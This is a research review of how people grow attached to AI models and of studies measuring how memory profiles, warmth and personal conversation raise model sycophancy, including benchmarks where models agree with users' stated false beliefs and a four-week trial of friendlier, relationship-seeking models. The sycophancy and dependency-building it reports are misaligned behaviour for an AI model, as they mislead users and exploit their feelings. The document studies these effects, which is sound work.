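In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University asked people to work with a computer and then rate its performance. People rated it more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating than when they gave the rating elsewhere, as if to spare its feelings. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises further experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured those on their own team, even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. People also preferred computers that flattered them, according to *Talking body*.

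If people apply social rules to assistants too, they should respond to warmth whether or not they are lonely, even when they know the assistant is not a person. The student would answer a question about her worries partly because ignoring it would be rude. This would support influence over selection as an explanation, since warmth would also affect people who had not come looking for company.

The evidence for the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA) has weakened, at least for older machines. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports a direct replication of the politeness experiment that found no effect. The researchers think people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots should still produce the effect, because they are newer and give stronger social cues.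 *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. The original experiments usually involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules, so they are a weak guide to how people respond to an adaptive assistant over months.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports experiments that measured closeness directly. People felt closer to the warmest version of a chatbot than to the least warm, by 0.76 points on the study's scale. Competence also mattered, with a difference of 0.41 points between the most and least competent versions. Good help with algebra may therefore make a student feel closer to an assistant before their conversations involve feelings.

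Adolescents in *I am here for you* (2025) compared a chatbot that spoke as if it were in a relationship with them with one that was open about being a machine. They found the relational chatbot more human-like and likeable, trusted it more and felt closer to it, but did not find it significantly more helpful. A company that measured only helpfulness could miss these other effects.

### Disclosure, comfort and craving

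In 1973 the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor described relationships as deepening in stages, from safe subjects to private ones, with each person's disclosure inviting a similar one in return. On this theory, the student would mention nerves before she mentioned her parents, and would go further if the assistant seemed to share something of its own. Studies reviewed by Namvarpour and colleagues found that people disclosed more deeply to chatbots that made emotional disclosures themselves. An assistant can imitate this exchange even though it has no private life to reveal. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) describes an account in which an assistant can create closeness and trust just by mirroring a user's language, because the mirroring simulates mutual responsiveness.

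But Small's work on confidants suggests that people do not always open up in stages. If people treat an assistant like a stranger on a plane, its memory could discourage them from confiding in it, since part of a stranger's appeal is that they will not bring the subject up again.

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why young children go back to a caregiver who reliably soothes them and protest when that person leaves. Applied to assistants, the theory predicts that people will turn to them most when upset and find it painful to lose access. One user quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues likened a change of model to "an unwanted breakup". The theory also allows that assistants may attract people who lack reliable comfort, since those who already have it have less need of another source.

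In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a theory of addiction in which wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain processes, so a craving can grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades. People might likewise open an assistant more often while enjoying it less. Some of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, which were mostly about companion products, fit this description. One user kept choosing the chatbot as exams approached, and another did well in hard classes but felt no happiness about it because their mind was still on the chatbot. But the first user may just have been putting off revision, and posts written after the fact cannot show whether enjoyment fell as use rose.

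Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, treat this as a conflict between well-being now and later. They quote someone who chatted for hours without a break and remarked that the AI "will never get tired". Most human confidants do get tired, which limits how long anyone can rely on them in one evening.

### One-sided bonds and systems that answer back

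Researchers often call attachment to a chatbot "parasocial". Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term in 1956 for the bond audiences feel with broadcasters who do not know them. If attachment to chatbots works the same way, people can feel close to something that cannot return the feeling, even when they know it cannot.

Critics object to the term "parasocial" because a television presenter cannot answer a viewer's letter during the programme or remember last week's. An assistant responds to what the user has just written, and its reply affects what the user writes next. Namvarpour and colleagues report that some researchers prefer terms such as "artificial intimacy", while others keep "parasocial" because the system has no experience of its own. The choice of term affects where people look for causes. A bond with a broadcaster grows mostly in the viewer's imagination, but a bond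 with an assistant can also grow through the exchange, as in the escalation that Singh and colleagues describe. The company can change how its model replies at each step of that exchange.

Namvarpour and colleagues offer an account of their own. They argue that a relationship with a chatbot comes to feel mutual through a combination of replies that fit the moment, a past that the two seem to share, and the impression that there is someone there. They call these contingent communication, relational continuity and perceived subjectivity. They drew the account from posts about companion products, but it can be applied to other things that people grow fond of:

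| | Replies that fit | A shared past | An apparent someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character in a novel | No | No | Yes |
| ELIZA | Limited | No | Limited |
| Assistant without memory | Yes | Only within one conversation | Depends on its manner |
| Assistant with memory | Yes | Yes, as far as its notes go | Stronger, because remembering also suggests a someone |

The last row shows how memory and manner work together. If the assistant tells the student that it has been wondering how her test went, the mention of the test comes from a stored note, and the claim to have been wondering comes from its human-like manner. Without the note, it could only have offered a general greeting. If it had the note but a plainer manner, it might have written "Test: Thursday", which few people would take as a sign of concern.

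Follow-up questions can have a similar effect. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot and had 22 adults talk to it for a month. When it pursued a subject, for instance by asking to hear more about how something had felt, participants were more inclined to see intentions behind it, and some felt pushed. One participant concluded that the chatbot had "a mind of its own".

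### Companionship as a choice

One reader replied to Jang's post that people like them were not confused about these relationships but were "consciously participating in them" as adults. Some researchers hold a milder version of this view. Yun and colleagues argue that people can know a chatbot is an engineered product and still treat it as a companion, and that the test is whether it leaves them with more clarity, choice and confidence. Namvarpour and colleagues describe an approach that judges chatbot use by its consequences, such as loss of control or time taken from things the person values, rather than by its frequency.

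The student has good reasons to choose an assistant for this, since it is patient and her parents will not overhear her if she types. But people's approval also helps shape the product. The users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its launch seemed to like it, so people's preference for an assistant's company is weak evidence that the company is good for them. Their choices can also depend on what they know. When Yun and colleagues showed participants the hidden instructions and user profiles behind their chatbot, some felt more in control, while others were disenchanted.

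### Predictions that need testing

The theories often agree that people will come to confide in a warm, attentive assistant. They differ more on how people will respond to changes. If disclosure deepens by stages, wiping an assistant's memory should make people return to safer subjects for a while. If people treat the assistant like a stranger on a plane, the wipe should make little difference or even lead them to disclose more. If they are attached to it as a source of comfort, they should turn to it more on bad days than on dull ones. Testing the theory of wanting and liking requires measuring both repeatedly in the same people, because researchers relying on a single survey would confuse a strong habit with strong pleasure.

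The two versions of the social-rules theory also predict different changes over time. If the response depends on novelty, it should fade as assistants become ordinary, but if people learn habits for dealing with machines, confiding in an assistant could become a lasting one.

None of the theories quantifies how much memory adds to the effect of a warm manner, or how much a warm manner adds to the effect of memory. Namvarpour and colleagues offer their account as a way of studying relationships, and do not claim that a feeling of reciprocity causes dependence by itself. Posts about companion products could not settle whether it does, because those products usually combine all three parts of the account. To separate the parts, researchers would need to give similar people assistants that differ in one respect at a time, and include people who came only for help with a practical task such as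 algebra.

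## What tests of models show about memory and agreement

Researchers can test a model without any users. They give it the same question many times, change only the text that comes before the question, and compare the replies. Any consistent difference must come from that text.

These tests can show that memory makes an assistant more agreeable, but they do not follow users over time, so they cannot show whether this leads people to confide more, return more often or become attached.

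### Advice with and without a memory

The most realistic of these tests used text from real people. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at American colleges to bring their usual questions to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student sent between 14 and 277 messages, about 90 on average, on topics including coursework, code, recipes and stress. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged about 34,000 tokens.

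The researchers then gave five models from 2025 ten requests for advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers tested each model with nothing else in its context window, with a student's whole conversation, and with a short memory profile drawn from that conversation. As a control, they also tested it with conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student.

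Another model, GPT-4o, read each reply and labelled it sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Suppose the student with the maths exam had ignored a friend's messages for a week and asked whether that was wrong. A reply saying only that she had to put her exam first would count as sycophantic. If it also said that a quick message would have been kind, it would not count, even if it flattered her in other ways. On a sample of 300 replies, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

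With memory profiles, the share of sycophantic replies rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with having no context. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 30% to roughly 75%. The 75% is approximate because the researchers adjusted their estimates for differences between the students.

| Model (all from 2025) | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the whole conversation | Change with a memory profile |
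|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT 4.1 Mini had the smallest of the three increases, but it could have risen by at most 27 points. With a profile, it reached about 89%, still the highest of the five models.

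For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. In the two models they could check, how well the model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it agreed.

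Part of a long conversation's effect has nothing to do with the user. The unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama results are the least reliable because the model produced nonsense after 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers had to leave those out.

GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, became no more agreeable when given either kind of personal context, so a model can receive a memory profile without flattering the user more. But in about four out of ten of its replies, it still found no fault.

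The researchers also tested whether models adopt a user's political outlook. Two models each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversation, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, access to the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer them from the conversation. When it inferred them very accurately, the ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model therefore has to infer a user's opinions to echo them, but a user's history can make it less likely to find fault even if that history reveals little about the user.

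The researchers could not test the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, because companies offer outside programmers the models without these features. They built their own profiles by a simple method, and a commercial profile might have a larger or smaller effect than theirs.

### When the memory contains a belief

Stored memories of what a user believes can distort a model's answers to factual questions, though many other stored facts, such as the date of an exam, are harmless. PersistBench, which Pulipaka and colleagues also used to test whether models keep subjects apart, has 200 cases that test for this distortion. In each, the answer should not depend on who is asking, but the model's stored memories include a relevant belief or trait of the user.

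The failures take three forms, which the student's profile can illustrate:

- **Belief agreement.** The profile records her view that people either have a maths brain or they don't. She asks how much practice improves results, and the assistant plays down practice.
- **Identity validation.** The profile describes her as someone who thrives under pressure. She asks whether last-minute revision works, and the assistant tells her that it suits people like her.
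- **User expertise.** The profile mentions that she tutors younger pupils. She asks about a teaching method she favours, and the assistant defers to her experience over the research.

Among 18 models from around the end of 2025, the median failure rate was 97.8% across all the cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5% of the cases, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed every one. Average failure rates across the models were 94.9% for identity validation, 92.4% for belief agreement and 92.0% for user expertise.

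These numbers look worse than a user's experience would be, for two reasons. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, as they did for the rest of the benchmark. They also had each model answer three times and counted the case as a failure if any one answer was bad. If a model gives a bad answer 72% of the time, the chance of at least one in three is:

1 − 0.28³ ≈ 0.98

So the median model may have given a bad answer as little as 72% of the time, and GPT-5.2 as little as 26% by the same calculation. Those rates are still high, and failures fell substantially when the researchers switched the memories off. The models were about as likely to fail when the question came at the end of a longer conversation.

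Two ways of filtering the memories worked poorly. A strict filter that passed on only memories worded much like the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it also withheld nearly everything useful, and failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the relevant memories instead, sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a student's belief about their maths ability is relevant to a question about maths practice. The assistant needs to take account of the belief without treating it as evidence. The most balanced results came from instructing models to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as fact.

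### A matching profile or any personal conversation

Meta's study of sycophancy, dated October 2026, separates the effect of knowing a particular user from the effect of having had a personal conversation with someone, which neither of those two tests does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people, each message designed to get a model to agree. They sent these to 14 models, the newest from around early 2026. The messages came after a one-paragraph profile of the person, a profile of somebody else, a long conversation, or a combination of these. Some of the long conversations were personal, while others covered only maths, science and coding.

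The test measured how often a model went along with a claim it should have questioned. The grading model's verdict matched the human verdict in about 92% of the examples checked.

| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of that person | +6.97 points |
| Profile of somebody else | Little change |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
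| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 points |
| Profile of that person, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Profile of that person, then a long conversation with them | +3.53 points |

A matching profile had the largest effect, raising inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A long personal conversation also raised agreement, but by less, and it did so even when the conversation was with a different person. Personal talk therefore seems to make models slightly more agreeable in general, and technical talk slightly less. If this holds for commercial products, a student who discusses only algebra would get a slightly more critical assistant than one who also talks about home.

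The profile also had less effect when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated it from the message. If a product places the profile at the start of the context window, the profile should affect replies most in the first exchanges of a new chat and less as the chat gets longer.

The finding about other people's profiles does not fit well with the suspicion that instructions to personalise are the main reason models become more agreeable. If any profile were enough to make a model agreeable, a stranger's should have worked too. But Jain and colleagues did not test a model with the wrong student's profile, and the two teams worded their prompts differently. Repeating the Reddit test with swapped profiles would help settle this.

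The average effect at Meta is far smaller than the 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the studies differed in their questions, standards and models. Neither figure estimates how much memory changes an ordinary conversation.

The way a user put a claim affected models' agreement more than the profile did. Without any personal context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. That gap of 20 percentage points is almost three times the effect of a matching profile. Part of an assistant's agreeableness therefore depends on how the user puts a claim, which makes it harder to blame the product alone.

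### Warmth and wrong answers

A warm manner may also make an assistant more likely to agree with its user's mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used a model to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations so that they sounded warmer but kept their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten conversations, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common myths and conspiracy theories.

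The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the researchers' example, someone who has been feeling low says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm version sympathises and agrees. The warm versions mostly kept their general knowledge and maths ability, so a developer relying on standard tests could miss the problem.

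Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. Simply instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied to this study in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The original replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, for instance, a small Llama model's score fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They blame the mismatch between casual training conversations and exam-like test questions, and argue that warmth is not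 the root cause.

The control groups in the two studies had different results. Cold training did little harm in one study, but neutral training did a lot of harm in the reply to it. Model size may explain the difference. The cold versions came from large models, while at least two of the three models in the reply were small, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), and small models may lose more from any retraining. The reply also used about ten times as many conversations.

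The paper's own results still suggest that warmth is part of the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on examples that resembled the test questions. The replies in these examples were either all warm or varied to suit the task, with a direct tone for maths, a firm one for doubtful claims and a warm one for distress. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, all three models scored lower after training on uniformly warm replies than after training on varied ones. The Llama model's score, for example, fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth and to 42% with a varied tone.

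The evidence therefore suggests that training a model to be warm about everything can make it less willing to correct people, and that a developer can avoid some of that by teaching it when warmth is appropriate. This is a narrower claim than "warm models are less accurate". If a student says she is miserable and then gets an equation wrong, the model should sympathise with her and still correct the equation.

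### From single replies to whole conversations

Tests of human-like behaviour also examine how a model responds to a user's attachment. In mid-2025, Kaffee and colleagues based the prompts of their INTIMA benchmark on 53 detailed posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One type of prompt comes from users who say their relationship with the assistant grew out of using it as a tool, which is the change this report examines.

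Of the four models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users revealed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness. OpenAI's o3-mini was more careful with vulnerable users. The researchers conclude that boundaries weaken when users need them most, though this describes Claude Sonnet 4 better than o3-mini. All four models explained their limits when users claimed that the assistant was growing or learning, so they could set boundaries but did so selectively.

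INTIMA uses single messages from people who are already attached, so it cannot show how attachment develops during a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to play the user in five-exchange conversations. Many human-like behaviours first appeared after the opening exchange. The study tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. Each model had 960 conversations, set in friendship, life coaching, career advice or everyday planning.

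The four models behaved much alike. They rarely claimed to have a body or a childhood, but in more than half of their messages they validated the user's feelings or views. Human-like behaviour was most common in the conversations about friendship and life coaching. Changing the subject was enough to make this behaviour more common, even though none of the models had a memory of the user.

The researchers also tested whether people notice these behaviours. They had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructed to show either many or few of them. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the chatbot 4 on average when it showed many and 3.25 when it showed few. This connects the benchmark to what people perceive, but finding a chatbot human-like in a short conversation doesn't show that someone would rely on it.

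*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) reports the test closest to the student's situation, in which personal talk and practical requests alternate. The researchers wrote conversations that moved between four levels of disclosure, from public facts to emotional vulnerability, then gave models the same message after different histories. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest in any of these tests.

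History changed the replies in 119 of 832 comparisons, or about one in seven. It most often affected whether the model accepted or questioned the user's account. The time users had spent on deeper subjects seemed to matter more than the most intimate thing they had said, though the researchers could not fully separate the length of the disclosure from its depth.

The effect also continued after the conversation moved on from personal matters. When a simulated user shared something personal and then returned to everyday subjects, 30 of 38 differences in behaviour were still detectable four exchanges later, at a little over half their original strength. In one conversation, the user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, then talked only about schedules and requirements. When the user later mentioned needing to find the marking criteria, the model's reply included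 "If searching starts another panic attack, stop, ground yourself". Without the earlier disclosure, it gave only scheduling advice.

People offering emotional support tend to handle this differently. Kwok and colleagues compared eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, with human supporters in an existing collection of conversations. All eight showed more empathy than the humans, validated and agreed more, and did more to keep the conversation going. For several behaviours, including agreement, models and humans differed most clearly in how they adjusted when the person moved away from a personal subject. In one human conversation, a supporter reassured someone who was anxious about failing a test, then simply asked "What was your score?" when the person turned to the result. By contrast, in a conversation about a building project, GPT-4.1 gave brisk encouragement about the budget before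 an emotional disclosure and consolation about the budget afterwards.

These exchanges all took place within single conversations, where the model still had the full transcript. A memory profile could carry the same concern into the next day's chat, but the researchers did not test that. A reminder about panic attacks might also be good care. Another AI model played the user, so the researchers do not know whether a real person would find such replies attentive or unnecessary, or whether the replies would affect what that person disclosed next.

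## A four-week trial of friendliness, memory and topic

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults in a trial of how people respond to a model over four weeks of weekday conversations. They randomly varied how friendly the model was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether people talked to it about their own lives or about politics.

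Lonely people were about as likely to get a friendly model as a cold one, so selection cannot explain a difference between the two groups at the end of the trial.

The researchers use "friendliness" to mean what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, which goes well beyond politeness. It includes humour, simulated emotion and claims to have had personal experiences, as well as behaviour that builds a bond, such as the model gradually revealing more about itself or showing a personal stake in the user.

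### A dial for friendliness

The researchers avoided using written instructions to set how friendly the model was, because users can talk a model out of them. In one of their tests, simulated users asked the model partway through a conversation to act more like a tool. Models that had only written instructions to be friendly dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, which roughly cancelled the effect of the instructions.

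They used a steering vector instead, which changes the model from the inside. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model revises the list. Call the list at one layer h. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, and the software adds some multiple of it, λ, to h:

h′ = h + λv

If h were just (2.0, 1.0) and v were (0.6, −0.4), a λ of +0.5 would give (2.3, 0.8) and −0.5 would give (1.7, 1.2). The later layers use the altered numbers, so the whole reply comes out warmer or colder. The trial used five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0 (the unchanged model), +0.5 or +1.

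To find v, the team used a method from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. Each training example consists of a message, a warm reply and a cold reply. Suppose that adding v doubles the model's probability of writing the warm reply and halves its probability of writing the cold one. The score for that example is:

ln 2 − ln ½ ≈ 1.39

Training adjusts only v, so that this score goes up when the software adds v and down when it subtracts v. One vector can therefore push the model in either direction. The about 16,000 examples came from conversations written by three AI models.

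*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 steering vectors and found that they worked best on traits that affect a text's overall structure and style. Many weakened when applied to a new kind of task. Kirk and colleagues tested their own steering method on 297 people before the main trial. People found the model friendlier as λ increased, almost linearly, and about equally coherent throughout. When simulated users asked strongly steered models to change their manner, the models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered middle version changed its manner as readily as models given written instructions, so the main results leave it out and compare the two friendly versions with the two cold ones.

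But the vector probably changed more than friendliness. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three smaller models and found that steering any one behaviour shifted roughly 22 to 33 of the others. In Kirk and colleagues' own tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as λ increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The friendlier models in the trial were therefore very likely more agreeable too, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two traits on participants.

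### Twenty short conversations

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to their version of the model for five to ten minutes each weekday. One group chose from 25 emotional and personal topics about health, careers and relationships. The other chose from 25 political issues, such as reform of the health service, and the model had instructions to argue for the policy.

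People rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was after each conversation. They answered questions about attachment every Friday, and filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, depression, anxiety and wellbeing at the start and end of the month. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 finished the trial, and the dropout rate was similar in every group.

A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the model, lasting 30 to 40 minutes. About a month later, 1,303 of them answered further questions. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker than comparisons within either study.

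The table gives average differences over the month of conversations, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | −4.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | No clear difference |
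| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

### Liking it less, missing it more

People found the friendly versions much more engaging at first, but their lead over the cold versions shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the 19 sessions after the first. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

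This is a problem for companies that train assistants on people's ratings, because a rater is in roughly the same position as a participant on the first day, when friendliness looks best. Ratings of helpfulness would not have had this problem, since participants found the friendly and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

Attachment grew even as the appeal faded. The researchers measured it mainly by what they call separation distress, which is how strongly people agreed with a statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were finished. This averaged 6.0 points higher with the friendly versions. It rose in all groups over the month, by 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with friendlier models. Over the same period, people's sense of being understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week, also slightly faster with friendlier models.

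Kirk and colleagues read this as early evidence for the theory that people can keep wanting something even as they like it less. The pattern fits, but sadness at an ending is a loose measure of wanting, since someone might feel much the same when an evening class ends. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, and it happened even among people who had spent the month arguing about policy with a cold model.

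At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% did, compared with 28% of those who had only had one session. Friendliness made no overall difference, because people with the coldest version also said goodbye surprisingly often. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse about the model afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% at any other friendliness setting.

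Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a λ of +0.5 and were lower at the friendlier setting of +1. The researchers suggest that people are put off when software claims feelings or experiences it plainly can't have. The trial tested only five settings, so it locates the peak only roughly, but it shows that a company could make its assistant more attractive as a companion by toning down its friendliness.

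The largest shift in the table is in how people saw the model. Those with friendly versions placed it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though the average participant still called it a tool. This view barely changed after the first week. Friendly versions also made AI in general seem 11.0 points more conscious and raised people's belief that it really is conscious by 4.9 points.

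None of this made people feel better by the end of the month. Friendly versions lifted mood slightly more than cold ones (by 2.9 points) right after a conversation, but the lift shrank with repetition. On the standard questionnaires, the difference in emotional health between the two groups was −0.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally vary. The plausible range was −0.10 to 0.06, so a meaningful benefit or harm to the average person is unlikely. The difference in social health was not significant either.

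### What personal topics added

In the table, friendliness had more effect than the topic on whether people saw the model as a friend and were sad to stop talking to it. The topic had more effect on whether they relied on it and were comfortable telling it private things, which is closer to what makes someone a confidant.

The effects of the topic also grew. In the first week, people who discussed emotional matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. The gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. This resembles the spiral in which confiding once makes it easier to confide again, and it happened among people who had not chosen to talk about their feelings.

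Some of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up. Someone who has spent a month debating housing policy has had few chances to share anything private. Reliance included having acted on the model's advice, which people are more likely to do after discussing their own career than after discussing the railways. The political model also argued a fixed position, and few people confide in someone who is trying to win a debate. These differences explain the growth less well, because the topics on offer were as personal in the first week as in the last.

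People who talked about their problems did not end up better off. At the end of the month, their emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations worse than that of people who had talked about politics. It was no worse than that of people who had only one session, while the political group's was 0.16 standard deviations better. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the emotional conversations as a missed opportunity rather than as harmful. The comparison with the single-session group was not randomised, and it has the odd implication that discussing public policy with a chatbot for a month improved people's emotional health. Perhaps people enjoyed spending ten minutes a day thinking about something other than their own troubles.

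The researchers found that, a month after a single session, people who had talked to a friendly version were no more likely to want AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one. They conclude that it takes repeated conversations to produce the effect. But people in the four-week trial answered this question on the day of their last conversation, while those in the single-session study answered it weeks after theirs. The effect of a month's use might also fade if people stopped for as long.

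### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so the researchers also sorted people by how their answers changed over the month. They looked at whether each person became more or less sad about conversations ending, and whether they came to like the model more or less.

| | Liked the model more over time | Liked the model less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Became sadder when conversations ended | 44.8% | 23.4% |
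| Did not become sadder | 12.7% | 19.1% |

The 23.4% who liked the model less but were sadder to leave it showed what the paper calls signals of dependency. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. Epidemiologists call the figure of 23 the number needed to harm, and a lower number means a bigger risk. An earlier version of the paper put it at 20. That version also gave 28 for emotional topics compared with political ones, and 12 for a friendly model on emotional topics compared with a cold one on politics.

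One in 23 is 4.3 percentage points. If the two groups averaged 23.4%, about 21% of people with a cold version showed the pattern, compared with a little under 26% of people with a friendly one. That would mean roughly five in six of the people who showed it with a friendly version would have shown it with a cold one too.

"Dependency" is too strong a word for this measure, which is based only on the direction of two trends. A person whose sadness rose slightly while their ratings fell slightly would count, and the last-week rise in sadness would have pushed many people towards the top row of the table. The classification required no diagnosis, and no evidence that people had lost control of their use or neglected anything else. The researchers also used a one-sided statistical test, which checks only for an increase and so makes one easier to detect. The figure does support the claim that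 a friendlier manner, by itself, moves some ordinary adults towards a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. If this also happens outside the trial, even a small shift would affect many people, because assistants have hundreds of millions of users.

### A memory that people noticed

The memory in the trial worked much like a commercial memory profile. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, the advice the model had given, and anything the model had said about itself, such as a name. At the end of each week, it condensed the daily summaries into a longer-term one. The software added these summaries to the model's hidden instructions, with an instruction to use them. For the other group, the model started afresh every day.

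Participants noticed whether the model had memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Yet memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional and social health. A few measures of the relationship improved over time with memory, but most showed no effect. Memory most clearly affected how people thought of the model. They placed it 3.0 points closer to a friend, about a fifth of the effect of friendliness, and AI seemed 4.5 points more conscious to them.

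Friendliness could also be mistaken for memory. People rated friendly versions 8.9 points higher than cold ones for seeming personalised, even when the model had no information about the user. A warm question about how someone is coping sounds as if it comes from a listener who knows them, and the person can connect it to last week's conversation from their own memory.

This result is a serious problem for the claim that memory drives attachment. If being remembered strongly increased attachment in its own right, four weeks of it should have raised scores on a friendship scale by more than 3 points. People plainly noticed the memory feature, so a failure of the feature can't explain the small effect.

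Still, the trial does not rule out smaller or more specific effects. The estimate for seeing the model as a friend had a margin of about 2.5 points either way. If the margins for the other measures were similar, memory could have moved them by a point or two without the researchers detecting it. The averages also combine people who discussed their lives with people who discussed policy. Remembering someone's views on planning law gives a model little occasion to show warmth, so if memory matters only in personal conversations, the average would show about half of its effect there. Each day also began with a choice from a menu of topics, which made it easy to start a new subject and drop the old one.

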